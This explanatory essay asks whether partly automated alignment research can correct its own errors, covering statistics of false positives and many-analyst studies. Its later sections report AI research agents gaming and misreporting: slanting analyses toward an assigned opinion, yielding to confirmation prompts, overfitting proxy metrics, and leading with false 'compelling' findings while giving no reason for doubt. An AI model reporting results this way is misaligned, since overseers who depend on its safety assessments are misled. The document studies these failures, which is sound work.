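# Can iterative, partly automated alignment research correct its own errors?

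## What an automated alignment research program does, and what self-correction requires

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It includes training methods that make a model less deceptive, tests that try to provoke misbehaviour, and tools for examining what happens inside a model. People used to do nearly all of this work, but in 2025 and 2026 research agents took on a growing share. These are AI models that plan an experiment, write the code, run it and report the result, working through many steps and sometimes for days.

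The main argument for automating alignment research is speed. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI labour may soon speed up the building of more capable systems, and if safety work on them still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, it will probably come too late.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) sketches a full program. Many copies of the current model work alongside people on techniques for aligning its successor. They finish by combining all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the successor is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the model after it. A mistake in one round can therefore pass into the next if the program doesn't find it.

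Some of this work is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" tasks, the only question is whether a metric improved. In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they can do little except think hard about the answer, and humanity's record at this is poor. Most of what research agents have done in public so far is close to number-go-up work.

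### The loop

A research agent works in a short, repeating cycle in which it proposes an idea, writes the code, tests the idea, records the outcome, shares the outcome with any other agents, and chooses what to try next. The research log is the chronological record of everything tried, including failures. Every so often, the agent or a person restates the headline, which is the main claim the program currently reports. A run is one continuous stretch of this work on a set task.

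In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents form teams, and "analysts" within each team search the log for untested directions. When a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge or split teams. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the model Claude with a shared forum and a scoring server. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) adds a leaderboard and a memory file that carries each agent's history from one session to the next. In all of these systems, what the agents record on one turn, including any wrong conclusions, shapes what they try on the next.

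### A run on sparse autoencoders

A small example shows the loop more clearly than the large programs do. Language models seem to represent concepts as directions in their internal activations (long lists of numbers), and they represent more concepts than the activations have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation using a few active units out of thousands. Researchers hope that each unit, or "latent", stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

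Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a real language model, so a sparse autoencoder's answers can't be checked directly. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead generated artificial activations from 16,384 features they defined. Their benchmark matches each latent to the feature it fits best and measures how well the latent's firing predicts the feature's. The measure is an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). A perfect score is 1. The best existing design scored 0.88, and a simple classifier trained on the correct answers scored 0.97, which seemed to be the upper limit.

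David Chanin then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and left it running overnight, as he recounts in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. A text file held the task and a list of ideas, and a simple script repeatedly prompted Claude to follow the file. Each pass was a "research sprint" in which Claude picked an idea, coded it, trained an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. F1 was 0.95 by morning and reached 0.97 within another day.

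Chanin wasn't absent, though. He read the sprints as they came in and edited the list of ideas, so that the next sprint started from a different file. Five changes made up the gain, and their origins are mixed:

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Refine the autoencoder's first guess once, using a 2010 algorithm | Claude found the paper and adapted it |
| Give more weight to training examples with large errors (a very minor gain) | Claude found the paper and adapted it |
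| Start with many active latents and reduce the number during training | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Block some training signals between nested parts of the autoencoder | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from him |
| Re-sort the latents by how often they fire | Chanin's idea, Claude's code |

In this example of partly automated research, Claude wrote the code and ran the experiments. Both Claude and Chanin supplied ideas, and Chanin had to push for variety because Claude kept building on whatever had worked first. Chanin also chose the benchmark and judged how much a score of 0.97 matters. Bowkis and colleagues expect this division of labour at an early stage of automation. They expect that agents will later invent the metrics and increasingly assemble the safety assessments themselves, while people take a role closer to that of a funding body reviewing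 a grant.

It remains unclear whether the F1 score of 0.97 on artificial data means that the tool reads real models better. The score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property people care about. When Chanin tried the refined encoder on real language models, Claude's preferred setting seemed to break, and the effects of gentler settings were hard to tell from noise. He suspects that Claude tuned its changes too closely to one synthetic model. Another researcher, whose Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method, hadn't tried that method on the standard real-model tests.

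### How a test can mislead

Training a network starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. Suppose an agent trains an old method and a new one side by side ten times, with a fresh seed for each pair, and the new one wins nine times. If the change did nothing, each pair would be a coin toss, and nine or more wins would come up in 11 of 1,024 cases, or about 1%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. It is not the probability that the claim is wrong. By convention, many researchers accept a result when the p-value is below 5%. If a useless change meets that threshold by luck, the result is a false positive.

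Tests also miss real effects. Suppose the new method would win 70% of pairs in the long run. Ten pairs will yield the required nine wins only about 15% of the time. This figure is the test's statistical power, its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. With forty pairs, 26 wins are enough to pass, and the power rises to about 81%. Small experiments tend to have low power, so a negative result from one is only weak evidence that the idea doesn't work.

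Chanin ran into this problem when he tried to confirm Claude's changes on real models. The results conflicted, and a proper evaluation of a single change could cost more than $1,000 in computing. He later audited the standard measures for such work in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He trained four similar designs from three seeds each, and on several measures the best design was different for each seed. The two measures that had given conflicting results for Claude's changes had a worse fault than noise. One gave lower scores, at some settings, the longer an autoencoder trained. The other ranked a perfect artificial autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Averaging over more seeds reduces noise, but it can't fix a measure that tracks the wrong thing.

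Research agents add a difficulty because they hill-climb, repeatedly changing a method to raise a measured score. Keeping whatever scores best keeps lucky results along with good ones. The usual guard is held-out test data, which the researcher never sees and which is used only to check a finished method. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents for this reason. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an automated search over about 2,500 designs for a misuse detector, in which gains on separate test data were smaller than the search's own scores had suggested. The paper attributes part of the early improvement to "climbing randomness". In Chanin's run, the headline result was measured on the same synthetic model that guided the search, and he agreed with a commenter that some of the gain was probably noise.

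All of this depends on the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In exploratory analysis, the researcher generates hypotheses by trying things and following up what looks promising. Confirmatory analysis tests one hypothesis, fixed beforehand, on new data. The 1% in the coin-toss example is correct only if the agent planned those ten pairs and that one comparison in advance. If the agent picked the method out of fifty because it had won nine times, the 1% no longer applies. Claude's sprints were exploratory, which is fine as long as nobody reports their results with the confidence that a confirmatory test would justify.

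### Four conditions

Science as a whole has often recovered from bad judgement by iterating. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which physicists gave up after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They add that iteration works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. So repetition by itself isn't enough. Self-correction means that someone detects an error, changes the claim and revises whatever relied on it, before serious harm follows. That requires four things:

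1. The error leaves a trace that somebody could detect.
2. Somebody has a reason to look for it, and the means.
3. The claim changes, and so does everything built on it.
4. This happens before anyone relies on the claim for something that matters.

One episode in the autoencoder run met all four, or nearly did. Because of a bug, one sprint tested nothing, yet Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. The evidence of the bug was in the code. Chanin told Claude to check whether the code was actually running, and Claude found the bug and redid the sprint before anything important depended on the result. Without Chanin's instruction, the idea would probably have stayed on the list of failures, since earlier sprints guided later ones and the bug could not have been detected from the F1 score.

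Each condition can also fail separately. For example, an error may leave no visible trace. When Claude's encoder refined its guess more than three times, it reconstructed activations better but tracked the true features worse. This was visible on synthetic data because the features were known. On a real model, someone watching only reconstruction would have seen an improvement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already found the same pattern in another design and warned that more expressive encoders can easily overfit.

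The ability to check for errors depends partly on money, as the $1,000 evaluations show. Researchers also need a reason to check, and they have one less often than it seems. When an idea fails, they are likely to ask why, but they are less likely to question a rising score because it is the result they hoped for.

An agent that detects a problem with its evidence may also fail to change its claim. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 biology questions with data files, then edited the files so that the evidence for the correct answer disappeared or pointed to a different option. When the evidence was removed, agents running on Claude models said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it 61% of the time and kept the old answer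 30% of the time. This happened partly because the questions forced a choice. Adding an "insufficient data" option cut the credit for unsupported answers by more than half, but it didn't help when the evidence was reversed. Prior knowledge seems to have been the obstacle in that case, because hiding the gene names on ten of the questions raised the share of runs that followed the data from 58% to 93%.

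Older models show a similar weakness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model. It found that in 68% of reasoning traces the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 26% they revised a belief after a refutation.

Self-correction in alignment, unlike in most other fields, depends on catching errors in time. An engineer who gets an F1 score wrong loses a few days, but a wrong safety assessment could put a misaligned model into use before anyone catches the error. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks the safe feedback that iteration needs.

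### Why a revised headline proves little

A program that hill-climbs will revise its headline result constantly even if it never finds a mistake, so frequent revisions are not evidence that it corrects itself. The autoencoder headline changed twice in about two days, from 0.88 to 0.95 to 0.97, and neither change corrected an error. The 0.88 had been right, and better scores replaced it. The correction that did happen, in the sprint with the bug, does not appear in those scores.

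A claim can also change for no good reason. Zhang and Li scored agents on how often they gave the right answer, reacted when the evidence for it was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but scored highest, at 56%. This was partly because it switched answers when the evidence was removed, though it never reported that anything was missing. When the scoring also required such a report, every agent fell to between 17% and 28%.

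A log that records reasons would help to tell these cases apart. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the agent records how strongly it believes each hypothesis and links every change in that belief to a specific piece of evidence. An agent without the protocol tested a hypothesis, gathered evidence, and moved on to the next hypothesis or test without ever stating a belief that the evidence could change. With the protocol, the agent still interprets the evidence itself, so it can record bad reasons, but a reviewer can then find them.

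Correcting an error can also require redoing the work that depended on it, which takes longer than rewriting a headline. Claude's sprints built on what earlier sprints had reported to work. If the apparent benefit of one of the five changes turned out to be noise, somebody would have to rerun the experiments that had assumed it was real.

Finally, a list of revisions includes only the errors that someone caught. Ten corrections could come from a program that catches nearly all its errors, or from one that makes a hundred and misses ninety. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of the total number of errors. Researchers could, for instance, get one by planting errors and counting how many the program reports.

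## How testing many hypotheses produces false headlines

When a run tests many ideas, some useless ones will pass by luck, and the expected number of false positives grows with the number of tests. Statisticians call this multiplicity. It particularly affects headlines because a program usually reports its best result, and luck helps determine which result scores highest.

### The familywise error rate

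Suppose an agent makes k tests of ideas that all do nothing. Each test has a probability a of giving a false positive, where a is the threshold for the p-value, and so a probability 1 − a of correctly giving none. If the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one makes no difference to the others, these probabilities multiply. The chance that all k tests come out clean is (1 − a)^k, and the chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

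familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − a)^k

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 23% for five, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. A stricter threshold lowers the chance, but with enough tests a false positive still becomes likely. In the coin-toss example, a useless method had about a 1% chance of passing, but an agent that tries 50 such methods has a 42% chance of accepting at least one.

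The rate is usually somewhat lower when tests share data or measure similar things. The formula also assumes that none of the ideas works, which is probably too pessimistic for most runs.

### How many of the positives are false

Suppose a run tests 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, at a significance threshold of 0.05 and with a power of 0.8. On average, it produces 16 true positives (80% of the 20 true hypotheses) and 9 false positives (5% of the 180 false ones). The log then contains 25 positive results, of which 9, or 36%, are false.

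The 5% and the 36% are easy to confuse. The threshold sets the 5%, which is the share of false hypotheses that pass. A reader of the headline wants to know the share of passing hypotheses that are false, which here is 36%. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate, and it depends on the base rate, the proportion of true hypotheses among those tested.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put this into a formula. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses, here 20/180. Then the share of positive results that are true is

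power × R / (power × R + a)

which gives 0.64, the same 16 out of 25. If the power and the threshold stay fixed and only the base rate changes, the picture changes a great deal:

| True hypotheses among the 200 | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| 50 | 40 | 7.5 | 16% |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 86% |

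Low power also raises the share of positive results that are false. If the experiments in the case with 20 true hypotheses had a power of 0.2, they would find 4 true effects and the same 9 false ones, so 69% of the positives would be false.

Nobody knows the base rate of true ideas among those that research agents try. There is some reason to think that making experiments easier to run lowers it, since a person who can run only five experiments will pick the five most promising ideas, while an agent that can run five hundred has less need to choose. Genetics offers an extreme example of a low base rate. Ioannidis considers a scan of 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the scan would find six of the ten, plus about 5,000 false leads. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a similar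 pattern in real results, from a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the fraction of would-be negative results that are reported as positive. If this fraction is one in ten in the 200-hypothesis run, the report contains about 16 true positives and 26 false ones, so 61% of its positives are false.

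Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that none of this proves the title's claim. They argued that the model treats a p-value of 0.001 as no better than one just under 0.05, and that even a 10% bias term removes most of the evidence a study could provide. The first point is useful to anyone reading a log, because among 180 false hypotheses about nine will reach 0.05, but there is only about a one-in-six chance that any will reach 0.001. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold and that his own examples range from 0.1% to 85% true, depending on the type of study. Another objection is that sorting hypotheses into true and false is artificial, because real effects come in all sizes. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, reran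 the model with several distributions of effect sizes. For a well-powered exploratory study with one true hypothesis to ten false ones and a moderate bias, the original formula makes 20% of positives true, and their simulations gave 17% to 20%.

Researchers also disputed whether findings become less reliable as more teams chase the same question, which matters for programs that run several agents at once. Suppose ten agents each test all 200 hypotheses on separate data. Together they get 160 true positives and 90 false ones. The false share is still 36%, which supports Goodman and Greenland, who denied that extra studies lower the quality of each finding. But if the agents share a forum that lists a hypothesis as confirmed once any agent gets a positive result, the list will include nearly all of the 20 true hypotheses and about 72 of the 180 false ones, making 78% of it false. The full record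 of results would separate most of the true hypotheses from the false ones, because a true hypothesis passes about eight of its ten tests and a false one usually passes none or one.

### Why nobody needs to cheat

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave reasons to think that bias among honest researchers could be much higher than one in ten. They coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices that a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to compare. Each option may be defensible, but bias arises when the researcher tries several and reports only the one that worked.

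To find out how much this matters, they generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, using a basic design of two groups of 20 observations. They then counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for someone testing a safety method.

| Freedom | False-positive rate | Possible equivalent in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
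| Two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Two honesty benchmarks, or their mean |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More training seeds if the first few disappoint |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | Adjusting for prompt length |
| Three conditions, with freedom to drop one | 12.6% | Three training strengths, with freedom to drop one |
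| All four together | 60.7% | |

Someone who uses all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect in noise, even though no single one looks alarming. At that rate, the 180 false hypotheses in the example would yield about 109 false positives, against at most 20 true ones. Even with a 1% threshold, using all four gives a false positive 21.5% of the time. Checking results as they arrive greatly increases false positives even by itself. A researcher who starts with ten observations per group, tests again after every new one, and stops at the first significant result or at fifty gets a false positive 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to having used interim results to decide when to stop.

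They also ran a real experiment on students this way and "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The reported statistics were correct, but the write-up left out a third song, about ten other measures, and that the experimenters had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. The analysis also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

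Researchers can do all of this in good faith. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs for a "too fast" reaction time that included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None is clearly wrong, so a researcher who hopes for a result can sincerely conclude that the cut-off that produces it is the right one. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recalled that everyone had known the practice was wrong, but only the way jaywalking is wrong. Their simulations persuaded them that it was "wrong the way it is wrong to rob a bank".

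Experiments on language models give researchers even more freedom, and they cost far less to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. The study ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the system prompt, how the number was presented, how outliers were treated and a few other details. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

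### One reported analysis can hide many

A researcher who runs only one test can still have this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a researcher who looks at the data, chooses the analysis that seems most sensible, and runs only that one. The researcher can truthfully say they didn't search for significance. But different data would have made a different analysis seem sensible, and that one could have been significant too. A p-value describes what would happen across all the data sets chance might have produced, so it has to account for the analyses those data sets would have prompted.

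Suppose an agent has results for a useless safety method on two equally large sets of prompts, one in English and one in Chinese. It plots both, notices a bigger difference in Chinese, thinks of a good reason for it, and tests only the Chinese prompts. Although it has run only one test, its chance of a false positive is almost 10%, just as if it had tested both sets and reported the better result.

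Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. One study reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The researchers insisted that they had tested a single hypothesis drawn from earlier work, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But an effect for red alone, or for pink alone, would also have fit the theory. The study also counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while another study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. The researchers could have made either choice and felt that they were following the literature.

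Gelman and Loken concede that it's odd to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never saw, but they reply that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning.

### The same data in many hands

How far apart can defensible analyses end up? Several projects have measured this by giving one data set to many teams.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 146,028 pairs of players and referees and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means the two groups have equal odds of a red card. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither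 their expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the spread in results.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular regions during a decision task. The organisers had fixed the questions beforehand, yet no two teams processed the data the same way. According to a later commentary, *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams that answered yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the nine questions. On five of them, the share was between 22% and 37%, so at least a fifth of the teams must have been wrong on each.

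The largest spread in estimates came from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams were to submit their plans before running any models, and everyone who finished became a coauthor whatever they found, which removed the usual reason to prefer a striking result. Of 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23 and calling it untestable with these data in 12. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common analytic decisions and surveyed the researchers' skills and beliefs, but these left 95% of the variation in the estimates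 unexplained.

Critics have said that the immigration hypothesis was too loosely specified. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that careful specification matters, but say they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. An alignment hypothesis such as "this training makes the model more honest" is at least as loose. Analysts seem to agree more often when a hypothesis is well established. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a technique that measures brain activity with light, at least 80% of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one data set, and they agreed less where earlier evidence was weak.

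All these teams worked separately, and readers could see every answer. A single researcher with the football data could try all 29 analyses and publish only the odds ratio of 2.93. That would take a person a long time, but research agents given the same freedom can produce a comparable range of results in hours.

### Uneven checking

Questioning disappointing results more than pleasing ones does more harm when the log is long. Suppose the agent in the 200-hypothesis run improves something in the setup of each of its 175 negative experiments and repeats each one once with new data. It recovers about three of the four true effects it had missed, but it also picks up about nine more false positives. It now has about 19 true positives and 18 false ones, so the false share has risen from 36% to 48%. If the agent had instead repeated its 25 positive experiments and kept only the results that passed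 twice, about 13 true positives and probably no false ones would have remained.

Checking can be uneven even when each check is reasonable. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) quotes the logs of two agents whose prompts gave them opposite views on immigration. Both got a similar negative estimate from a simple model. One agent recorded it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned a further adjustment. Adjusting for country is reasonable, but only the agent whose assigned view the estimate contradicted planned to do it.

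An error that favours the headline can therefore last a long time. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the 73-team project and reported that researchers' own views on immigration had influenced their estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, then found a coding error that had effectively removed 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the claim. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau would have had a much stronger reason to look for the error if it had made their effect disappear, though this case doesn't show how carefully they checked their code.

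### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

Research agents revise their hypotheses as results arrive, so they can end up checking a hypothesis against the same data that suggested it. This is hard to notice during a run. Suppose an agent tests a useless method on 20 types of prompt. As calculated above, there is a 64% chance that at least one type shows a significant improvement. If medical prompts do, the agent revises its hypothesis to "the method works on medical prompts", searches the log for evidence, and finds the same significant result. The revised hypothesis could not have failed this check, because it was based on that result. Since the method is useless, the hypothesis would pass a test on new medical prompts only about 5% of the time.

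After dozens of revisions, a headline may seem to be supported by hundreds of experiments when most of them were only used to shape it. The effect size is unreliable for the same reason. Neves and colleagues found that when statistical power is low, even real effects often reach significance only if chance exaggerates them, so a method picked for its large effect will tend to do worse when tested again.

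This can mislead careful people. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task, then decided to repeat the study before publishing. If the effect was as large as the first result suggested, the new sample had a power of over 99%. The second study gave a p-value of 0.59. The power estimate came from the first data set, so any luck that inflated the first result probably inflated the estimate too.

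### What exploration does and does not excuse

Much of this searching is legitimate, and a program that tested only what it had planned in advance would discover very little. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time. Similarly, Vaccaro does not regard trying fifteen prompts before settling on one as misconduct in itself. In the 200-hypothesis run, only 10% of the hypotheses were true, but 64% of those that passed were. Those that passed make an excellent list for an agent choosing its next experiment, because a false lead takes little more than another test to rule out.

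Dead ends and changes of mind are acceptable in exploratory research, but its p-values shouldn't be used as confirmation. Some researchers answer that a paper should simply report what they found. Gelman and Loken sympathize, but point out that these researchers can then no longer say that a result this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

Failed tests still need to be reported. A reader who sees 25 positive results and doesn't know about the other 175 tests can't work out that chance alone would produce about nine. Simmons and colleagues would let researchers explore as much as they like if they disclose every measure and condition or follow up with an exact repeat of the analysis that worked. A developer who uses one of the 25 results in an overall safety assessment without testing it further accepts a 36% chance that it is false.

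## What AI agents report when they choose the analysis

In the 200-hypothesis example, the agent was assumed to run each test once and report every significant result. Real research agents also decide which analyses to try, when to stop, and which result to present as the main finding. Several experiments from 2026 measured what agents do when they can make these choices. Nearly all used social-science or health data, and some reused the immigration question from the 73-team project, which allows a comparison with human researchers.

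### Agents with opposed beliefs

Miao and colleagues picked four questions on which published studies disagree: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. They gave each agent a real data set and a short paragraph describing the agent's beliefs. On immigration, for example, half the agents were told that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other half that they wanted the laws relaxed. The researchers also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and never asked for a particular result.

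Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten statistical models, logged the results and its reasons, and used the log to choose the next ten. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. Twenty agents did this for each belief on each question, for a total of 160 runs. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Agents assigned pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those assigned anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowers support. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, meaning 2 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap among 42 human teams was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. This comparison is rough because the human gap comes from the Borjas and Breznau study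 with the coding error.

A second experiment doesn't depend on the human figure. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration numbers among countries and survey years, which broke any real link to welfare attitudes, and ran the agents again. The two groups still reported opposing effects, with a gap of 0.008, so each group had picked out noise that suited its belief.

Agents with opposed beliefs also diverged on the other three questions. On immigration, the gap persisted when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 instead. It also persisted when all agents had to estimate the same quantity, using one prescribed measure of immigration and one of welfare support, though they could still choose the countries, years, control variables and type of model.

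### Exploration, selection and review

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could see when the results of agents with opposed beliefs diverged. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened from round to round, and again when each agent chose its main finding. Both stages contributed substantially to the final gap.

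The widening during the rounds came from differences in which measure of immigration the agents used. The data contain measures of stock (the share of residents born abroad) and of flow (net arrivals per year). Models that use stock mostly give negative effects, and models that use flow are much more likely to give positive ones. The odds of using flow in a given model were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Either measure is reasonable, but favoring one can slant a log even if the log is complete. Checking whether an agent's headline result is typical of its own log would therefore catch only the bias from choosing which result to report.

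Reviewers who saw only the chosen analysis mostly approved of it. An AI reviewer using a different AI model passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 (78%). They received about as much detail as a published paper gives, with no indication of the other 99 models. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between the opposed beliefs, and the gaps reported above are all among analyses that passed.

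These pass rates are somewhat inflated, because another AI agent had already repaired errors in the statistics and the reviewers had to pass anything that a competent researcher could defend. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A stricter reviewer would probably still have missed the bias, because it came from how the agents chose among analyses, and the reviewers saw only one analysis from each agent.

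### Do newer agents still follow the prompt's opinion?

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts after fixing a data file that listed the wrong country for some respondents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result was much the same as before. Of the anti-immigration agents whose work passed review, 13 of 18 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent on either side reported a significant effect in the direction of its belief.

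Earlier studies also found agents fairly hard to sway. Miao and colleagues cite two, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026). In both, standard prompts and prompts that leaned in one direction shifted the results only modestly, and agents inflated their estimates only when explicitly prompted to.

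A mere statement of belief may have had more effect in the 160 runs partly because the instructions gave the agent many chances to act on it. They told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round and required 100 models that varied in seven respects. The immigration prompts also told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. Miao and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

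A leading prompt can also change an agent's conclusion. In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues published two studies of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In one of them, each agent ran the same open-ended analysis 20 times, according to the blog post *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026). Another post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that a prompt inviting confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agent chose different results to report.

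The other study asked agents whether published findings could be reproduced. With a confirmatory prompt, Codex recognised 74% of the reproducible findings, up from 62%, but caught only 60% of the irreproducible ones, down from 90%. This is worrying for any program that uses agents to check each other's headline findings, because a checker told what answer to expect will look more accurate as long as most of the findings are true, even though it misses more of the false ones.

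Neutral prompts don't remove the problem either, because agents vary from run to run. *AICodingAgents Method* compared repeated runs on the immigration question and found that Codex's methods varied about as much as those of human research teams, while Claude Code's varied nearly three times as much. Someone who runs a neutral agent twenty times and keeps the report they like best has selected the result, and a reader couldn't tell from the prompt or that one log.

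### Asking for a compelling finding

People who use research agents seldom assign them a political belief, but they often ask them to find something. Gunsilius and colleagues tested the effect of such requests using 100 artificial data sets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme. Each data set had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of these outcomes.

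According to the prompt, the team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The prompt also encouraged the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. The agent had to regress an outcome on whether the person had been in the programme, but it chose the outcome, the follow-up date, any subgroup and the exact model.

A test fixed in advance would be significant on about 5% of such data sets. An agent that tested each of the 18 combinations of outcome and date once, and reported the best, would reach about 60% if the outcomes were independent. The four agents did the following:

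| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Tests the agent said it had run (median) | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening said the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% | 54% |

The last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant finding. Opus counted the most tests and led with a false finding least often, so the amount of searching doesn't explain the differences. The agents also differed in candour. Combining the columns gives the share of all reports that led with a false finding and offered no concrete reason to doubt it in the opening: about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus.

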